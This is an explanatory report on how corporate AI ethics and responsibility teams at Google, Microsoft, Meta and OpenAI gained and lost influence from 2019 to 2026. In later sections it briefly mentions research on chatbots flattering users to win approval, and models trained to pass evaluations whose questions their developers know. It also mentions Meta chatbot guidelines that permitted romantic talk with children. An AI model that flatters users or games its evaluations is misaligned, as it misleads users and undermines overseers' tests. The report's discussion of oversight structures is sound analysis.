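Google had long reviewed its researchers' papers before publication. Managers had held up the company's first paper on fairness for months. Mitchell had to attend several rounds of meetings with lawyers over a paper on detecting smiles, a topic she had chosen partly because it was pleasant. An employee who knew the review process told Simonite that resistance to research grew as it came closer to search and advertising.

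Gebru had a very different experience at Microsoft. She was working in its research division when she and Joy Buolamwini published *Gender Shades*, which exposed errors in a Microsoft product. She had given her managers little warning. A product manager questioned her about the study, but the lab then promoted the *New York Times* coverage of it on its homepage. Microsoft deliberately kept its researchers at some distance from the business, which suggests that a company can tolerate criticism from its own staff if product executives do not control publication.

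The academic blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science judged that the faults of the paper in the Google case did not warrant retraction. It accepted that a company has a legitimate interest in protecting trade secrets and catching mistakes, but argued that withdrawing a paper for being too negative or leaving out some references is harder to justify, since readers disagree about which omissions matter.

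Employer approval also distorts the published record in a way readers can't see. After Gebru left, the Google researcher Nicholas Carlini complained in an internal email that company lawyers had altered another paper on language models. He said the changes played down the problems he had found and removed references to Google's technology. In April 2021, founding editors of a new AI ethics journal proposed that industry researchers disclose who vetted their work and how, and that companies create channels for whistleblowers.

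Google failed to suppress the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, partly because Bender had a tenured university post. Language Log's *Stochastic parrots* lists the paper's authors as Bender, Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and "Shmargaret Shmitchell", evidently a joke on Mitchell's name. The published version does not name the three other members of the Google team who worked on it.

### Microsoft closes its Ethics & Society team

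Microsoft's Ethics & Society team worked with product designers and did little of this kind of research. Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI wrote the company's rules, but designers often did not know how to apply them. The team showed them how and created rules where none existed, a former employee told Platformer, which broke the story of the closure in *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*. The team also made a role-playing game, Judgment Call, in which designers imagined and discussed the harm a product might do. At its largest, in 2020, the team had about 30 people, including engineers, designers and philosophers.

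In 2022 Microsoft was rushing to put OpenAI's models into its products. The team tested one of the first of these products, Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from written descriptions. Given only an artist's name and a medium, the software produced images almost impossible to tell from the artist's own work. The team warned in a memo that this could hurt artists' livelihoods and Microsoft's reputation. It suggested blocking the names of living artists and setting up a marketplace for their work. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft did neither before releasing the tool in several countries. Microsoft said it had modified the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns.

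That October Microsoft cut the team to about seven people and moved most of the others elsewhere in the company. In a meeting recording obtained by Platformer, John Montgomery, a corporate vice president for AI, explained the decision by saying that the chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, were putting great pressure on staff to get OpenAI's models to customers quickly. When an employee asked him to reconsider, he declined, but he promised that the team was "evolving" and would not disappear, because more of its work would happen inside product teams. On 6 March 2023 he told the remaining members that Microsoft was eliminating the team as part of a round of 10,000 job cuts. Meta had disbanded its Responsible Innovation team six months earlier.

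Microsoft replied that over six years it had increased the number of people in its product teams and the Office of Responsible AI who were accountable for its principles. Meyer (2023), in *Microsoft’s A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal*, took this to mean that the product teams now had enough of these people themselves. Microsoft still had three groups working on AI risks.

Montgomery's argument also has some merit, because seven people in a central office could not practise embedded ethics across Microsoft, whereas staff inside the product teams might. But whether the arrangement works depends on what the transferred staff do next and who sets their priorities. An ethicist who reports to a product manager with a launch deadline is in a weak position to ask for a delay. Microsoft's statement also counted people who are "accountable" for the principles, a much broader group than those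 who work on ethics full-time.

### What ethics workers told researchers

Google and Microsoft are unusual cases because most disputes inside companies never reach the press. Three interview studies give a broader picture: *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021), *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) and *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024).

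| Study | Interviews | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Rakova and colleagues | 26, at 19 organisations, in late 2019 | People in product management, law, policy, engineering and other jobs; 21 were in the United States |
| Ali and colleagues | 25, alongside about 40 hours at talks and other events in 2022 | Mostly current or former ethics workers; four worked in machine learning without this focus |
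| Ahlawat and colleagues | 26, at eight companies, from February to July 2023 | US engineers, product managers and researchers; half worked for social media companies |

All three groups of researchers found participants partly through personal recommendations, so none of the samples is representative. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, many of whom refused because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. Participants mostly described their own work, and readers cannot check their accounts because the companies are anonymous. The studies are better evidence of how ethics workers win or lose arguments than of how often each happens.

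In 2019 much responsible AI work was informal. Eleven of the 26 people whom Rakova and colleagues interviewed volunteered to do it on top of their official jobs, and 14 worked on it alone. Most described their organisations as reactive, and bad publicity was the most common reason to act. Some people won support by asking in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out about a problem. At a workshop on the findings, several groups recommended creating a veto over AI systems and letting nobody in the company overrule it.

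By 2023 some companies required ethics review as part of a product's release, but this did not necessarily give reviewers control. An applied scientist at a company with well-defined procedures told Ahlawat and colleagues about joining a major project three months before launch and being instructed to do their best, because "it doesn't matter what you find or what you think".

Ahlawat and colleagues found that ethics staff had much more influence over measuring problems than over fixing them. Measuring a problem takes a product team little effort, but fixing it can mean delaying a launch or removing a feature. One team managed to add a fairness measure to the system its company used to compare versions of a product, but could not make engineers act on the results. Several participants still thought product managers should make the final decision, because managers knew more about costs and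 benefits to users.

Ali and colleagues identified three obstacles that help to explain the imbalance. Launch dates take priority, so teams often ask for ethical advice when it is too late to change much. Companies reward people for measurable results such as revenue and user numbers, which preventive work rarely produces. Frequent reorganisations also break up the personal relationships that ethics workers depend on, and one intern had three managers in three months. Ali and colleagues also asked ten product managers they knew at large technology companies about responsible AI teams. Six replied, and only one had heard of such a team at their company. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that some of these teams were almost unknown to the people they most needed to persuade.

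In a 2019 study, Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd looked at the beliefs behind such obstacles by studying "ethics owners", the employees responsible for ethics in technology companies. According to Ali and colleagues' summary, three common attitudes in the industry worked against these employees: faith in technical solutions, meritocracy and markets.

Without formal authority, ethics workers had to rely on tact and friendships, and they took a personal risk when they objected. A man who had started his company's AI ethics work told Ali and colleagues that he left because he expected to become a whistleblower with no protection. Participants thought the risk was greater for people from marginalised groups, who often felt most obliged to speak up, and many mentioned Gebru as an example.

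### Was it ethics washing?

A charge of ethics washing can be about motive (the company set up its ethics team for show) or effect (the team changes nothing).

The claim about motive does not fit the origin of Google's Ethical AI team well. Alex Hanna, one of its researchers, said in BloombergQuint's *Google Turmoil Exposes Cracks Long in Making for Top AI Watchdog* that the team existed because Mitchell had pushed for it, not because Google felt "particularly magnanimous". But Google willingly benefited from the team's reputation. When Dean presented BERT to journalists in October 2019 and was asked whether it would learn sexist language, he said Google always looked for such problems and cited the work of people like Mitchell and Gebru. Just over a year later, Google told them to withdraw a paper about the same risk. That comes close to ethics washing, even if nobody planned it.

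Simonite describes several changes that Google's Ethical AI team brought about, so the claim about effect is too strong. Gmail's Smart Reply, which suggests answers to emails, used to suggest "he" when referring to an engineer. A team member raised this quietly with an engineer on the project, and Google stopped the feature from suggesting gendered pronouns. The cloud division adopted the team's model cards. The team also helped persuade Google to limit its face recognition service to identifying public figures for vetted media customers, while Microsoft and Amazon sold more general services. The Smart Reply fix cost little, but Google gave up possible revenue by limiting face recognition.

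Ali and colleagues also reject ethics washing as too simple an explanation. They prefer "decoupling", a sociological term for a gap between an organisation's official policies and what it does or achieves. Decoupling can occur even when staff are sincere and sometimes succeed, and it fits the evidence better than deliberate deception does. It does little to excuse the companies, however, because their executives could have closed the gap by giving these teams more authority.

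Ahlawat and colleagues found that ethics workers made the most progress when they could present a problem as a legal risk, a product flaw or a public relations crisis. They call the result "minimum viable ethics", after the minimum viable product, the most basic version that a company can release. Legal risk was the most effective argument, and one participant said that a single lawyer who called something a legal requirement could override any amount of disagreement among executives. But relying on it narrowed the teams' work. Some teams moved staff to legal compliance, which left fewer people for questions such as how much control users should have. A manager working on fairness said that if a fix hurt the product and there was no apparent legal risk, there was "virtually no way" to get it started.

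## Ethics work moves into model, product and policy departments (2023 to 2026)

Before Ahlawat and colleagues began their interviews, Google had already expanded Jen Gennai's Responsible Innovation team, which checked projects against the company's AI Principles, and moved it into the Office of Compliance and Integrity. Google, which wanted more centralised governance across its products, announced the change in its *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022).

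### Google's reviewers join risk management

The team could call on volunteers. Google lets employees spend a fifth of their working hours on their own projects, and the number who used this time to look for fairness and human rights problems in AI products rose from 75 to 423 in about a year. A specialist group called ProFair also tested products for bias.

The reviewers still had some power over important technology. Parti and Imagen, two Google models that made pictures from written descriptions, could have produced deepfakes, violent images and pornography. At first, Google blocked the models from depicting people, even in internal tests. Employees were disappointed, partly because other companies' models had no such limit. Researchers then generated 20,000 artificial faces, found that an existing classifier worked well on them, and began to allow pictures of people as long as no face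 looked like a photograph. This reduced the risk of deepfakes, but Imagen still tended to give people lighter skin and to match jobs to Western gender stereotypes, and Google decided not to release it to the public.

A year later Google was more willing to take the risk. According to its *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023), staff weighed the danger of deepfakes and misinformation against the benefits of realistic pictures of people for small businesses and creators, and agreed to release the technology with strict testing and filters.

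Google carried out more than 500 AI Principles reviews in 2023, over twice as many as in 2022, and said it reviewed every generative AI project. To handle the volume, it was merging the reviews into enterprise risk management, its company-wide system for handling business and legal risks. Staff checked early product designs against current law, expected legislation, technical standards and the AI Principles. This change fixed a weakness in the original procedure, which seemed to let teams choose whether to request a review. But it also made ethical objections compete with legal ones, which carry more weight.

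In early 2024 Google broke up the Responsible Innovation team. Gennai left suddenly, and 90 per cent of the staff moved to the trust and safety team in the global affairs division, according to Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*. Employees questioned whether Google could still meet its goal of developing AI responsibly.

The break-up may have changed the reporting line less than it seemed to, because Gennai's team had started out in global affairs, whose head, Kent Walker, also ran compliance. The work itself was more likely to change, since trust and safety teams mostly write and enforce rules about harmful content and misuse. A reviewer who used to assess whether Google should build something might now test its output instead.

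### Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI

In November 2023 The Information reported that Meta was splitting up its central Responsible AI team, a different group from the Responsible Innovation team it had closed in 2022. Most members went to the generative AI product group and others to AI infrastructure. Meta said it would keep investing in safe and responsible AI and that the former members would continue to support this work across the company.

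Meta also planned to automate many of the checks that other departments made before a launch. In May 2025 NPR reported, citing internal documents, that software would take over up to 90 per cent of risk assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an immediate decision with a list of requirements. Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new or complicated issues. However, the documents showed that it was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. Zvika Krieger, who had led the Responsible Innovation team, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts, and that earlier self-assessments had sometimes become box-ticking exercises.

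Human reviewers can also approve harmful rules. In August 2025 Reuters published details of Meta's internal guidelines for chatbots, which allowed the bots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. Reuters reported that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the guidelines, as had its chief ethicist. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. It said that the passages were mistaken and contradicted its policies, and that it had removed them. Reuters did not report what the ethicist had read or argued, but the ethicist's review did not keep the passages out of the approved guidelines.

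Microsoft kept its central Office of Responsible AI and hired more people. Natasha Crampton, who headed the office, wrote in May 2023 that nearly 350 people at Microsoft worked on responsible AI, 129 of them full-time. A year later, in its first transparency report on the subject, Microsoft counted more than 400, over half of them full-time. Full-time staff grew by more than half soon after Microsoft closed its Ethics & Society team. This growth supports the company's claim that it was still investing in the work, but the totals don't show how many of these people worked directly with designers, as the closed team had.

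OpenAI had one dedicated ethicist, Chloé Bakalar, from August 2025 to July 2026. The company argued that it didn't need an ethics department because the work should be spread across its teams. Microsoft had defended its cuts similarly. But when ethics is a small part of many people's jobs, no particular person is responsible for objecting to a launch. OpenAI also reportedly disbanded its mission alignment and preparedness teams in 2026, though neither was an ethics team.

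Some laboratories have meanwhile given philosophers a direct part in building models. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the philosopher Amanda Askell leads work on Claude's character, including how it should treat people and what it should value. This is a fairly pure form of embedded ethics because the philosopher helps make the product, which is a different job from deciding whether the company should release it.

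### Google moves its researchers closer to the models

In February 2024 Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating pictures of people after it had drawn, among other things, Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era German uniforms. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, said Google had tuned the software to show a range of people but had failed to account for requests where a range was clearly wrong. Google already knew that image generators could produce stereotypes, and had held back Imagen partly for that reason less than two years earlier, but the remedy it released in Gemini was crude.

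Two months later, Pichai told employees in *Building for our AI future* that the Responsible AI teams in Google Research would join Google DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". Other responsibility teams had recently moved to trust and safety, where Google was investing more in testing. He also promised standard launch requirements for AI features and more red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave.

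In the same memo, Google moved all of its large-scale model building into Google DeepMind. If the ethics researchers had stayed behind, they would have been in a division that no longer built the systems they most needed to study. The transfer probably included whatever remained of the Ethical AI team, which had always been part of Google Research.

An undated Google DeepMind job advertisement gives one example of how ethics staff can work closely with model teams. The company wanted a manager to lead ethics and safety reviews, speak to model teams early, run workshops with outside experts, and regularly present assessments to its Responsibility and Safety Council, though others would make the final decision.

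Iason Gabriel, a political philosopher who joined DeepMind in 2017, may have had more influence on the models themselves. In a 2020 paper he argued that the hard part of giving a machine values is deciding who gets to choose them, because people in a free society reasonably disagree. He later studied flattery by chatbots, which may arise because telling users what they want to hear is the easiest way to win their approval. According to Huxiu's *DeepMind伦理学家Iason Gabriel* (2026), this research has influenced how Google trains Gemini. His team also developed a framework for judging a model's behaviour that considers the AI system, its user, its developer and society. Huxiu reported that DeepMind staff already use it.

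If that account is right, Gabriel achieved what a reviewer who arrives just before launch rarely can. By then the company has paid for the training, so the reviewer can usually ask only for a filter or a warning.

When the same people build a model and test it, they know the questions and can train the model to pass. Google addressed this in 2024, when it highlighted DeepMind research that separated "development" evaluations from "assurance" evaluations. Google had explained the difference in its first technical report on Gemini, in December 2023. Developers use development evaluations during training to improve the model. A group outside the development team runs assurance evaluations at important milestones, on data the developers haven't used, and gives the developers only general findings. A laboratory can therefore give testers some independence without moving them to another department,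 although everyone still answers to the same leadership.

### Google drops its list of forbidden uses

In February 2025 Google replaced its AI Principles with three broad commitments: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. It removed the section in which it had promised not to build AI for weapons or surveillance (SiliconANGLE, 2025). James Manyika and Demis Hassabis announced the change. Manyika, now a senior vice president at Google, was once an unpaid fellow of DeepMind Ethics & Society.

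Manyika and Hassabis gave several reasons in Google's *Responsible AI*. Billions of people now used AI, and the G7 and the International Organization for Standardization had published their own frameworks. Countries were also competing to lead in AI. Manyika and Hassabis thought democracies should win, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that "supports national security".

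Google still promised to respect widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. For each project, it would ask whether the benefits substantially outweighed the risks, and whether the customer needed custom research or only a general-purpose product. The old principles had contained similar tests, but they had also listed things Google would not do.

The deletion most affects the people who review projects. Under the old rules, a reviewer could reject a system without discussing its benefits if its main purpose was to injure people. Now the reviewer has to persuade others that the system's harms outweigh its benefits, and a senior executive who wants the contract can weigh them differently.

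In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI. *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (Axios, 2026) reports that several employees said publicly that they had resigned over the deal. Huxiu reported that the agreement covers any lawful government purpose and breaks a condition of DeepMind's 2014 sale that ruled out military use. The 2018 list would have given employees who objected a company rule to cite, but it might not have prevented the deal. It banned technology whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people, and Google could have argued that a general-purpose model does not fit that description.

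### The responsibility team leaves DeepMind

By February 2026 Google had separate procedures for models and for the products that use them. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind that approves model releases. Central risk reviewers and several other forums examine applications. Above them, an AGI Futures Council of senior managers and members of Alphabet's board makes recommendations about the long-term effects of artificial general intelligence. The council can only advise, whereas DeepMind's original ethics board had further powers, according to an unnamed source.

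On 5 August 2026, Pichai and Hassabis announced in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis would hand over daily management of DeepMind and become its chair. Koray Kavukcuoglu took charge of the Gemini models, the research and the Gemini app, and reported to Pichai. Axios reported that Gemini 3.5 Pro was already months late. In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, Nolan (2026) blamed such delays for the laboratory's troubles.

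Later that month Erin Woo of the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Google was moving DeepMind's AI responsibility team, about 90 people, to global affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) gave early September as the date. According to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026), the team tested models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and studied chatbots' psychological effects on users. Other companies would give some of this work to an AI safety team.

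According to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which summarizes the *Journal*'s report, staff objected because they feared their research would become less independent. They also expected to see less of what the Gemini developers were doing, which would make it harder to know what to investigate. Some asked to join research teams that were staying in DeepMind, but managers refused.

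Google replied that many of its teams worked on safety and responsibility, and that bringing the responsibility teams together was "strengthening their ability to inform safety for our models and products".

### Access to developers and independence from them

Google's two transfers went in opposite directions, though it justified both by saying that people would be closer together.

| | 2024 transfer | 2026 transfer |
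|---|---|---|
| Staff | Responsible AI teams in Google Research | About 90 people in DeepMind's AI responsibility team |
| Destination | Google DeepMind, which builds the models | Global affairs, which handles lobbying and policy |
| Google's reason | To work near the model builders | To bring responsibility teams together |
| Main risk | Pressure from managers with launch dates | Less access to developers, and pressure from policy staff |

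There is a reasonable case for the second move, from DeepMind to global affairs. At DeepMind, the team answered to a new head who had to deliver overdue models, and Ali and colleagues had found that launch dates were one of the main obstacles to ethics work. After the move, the team no longer answered to him. It also joined the same division as trust and safety, which had absorbed most of Gennai's reviewers, so people who found a fault in a model could more easily warn those who checked the products built on it.

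But global affairs has its own interest in the results, because it lobbies governments on which rules to adopt. A study that finds chatbots making some users' mental health worse, or a test that finds a model helpful to someone building a biological weapon, could strengthen the case for rules that Google opposes. A policy executive might want to delay such a study or soften its wording. The dispute over "Stochastic Parrots" showed how much trouble a company's managers can cause after the research is finished. There is no evidence that global affairs has interfered with this team's work, but the team had good reason to worry that it might.

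Their concern about access is at least as serious. Testing a model for dangerous knowledge often means working with it before release, sometimes without its usual safeguards. Testers also need to know what has changed since the last version. A formal right to request information only partly replaces daily contact, because people can't request a document about a plan they have never heard of. Google argued in 2024 that embedded ethics work has this practical advantage.

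The 2026 transfer is therefore a poor trade of access for independence, since the team could lose some of both. If Google had mainly wanted independent testers, it could have put them under a committee of the board, away from model development and lobbying. It could also have guaranteed them early access to models, the right to publish and a vote in DeepMind's Launch Review forum. With those guarantees, the team might do well even in global affairs. Google offered none of them in its public statement, which referred to the team's ability to "inform" safety, a much weaker power than the right to stop a release.
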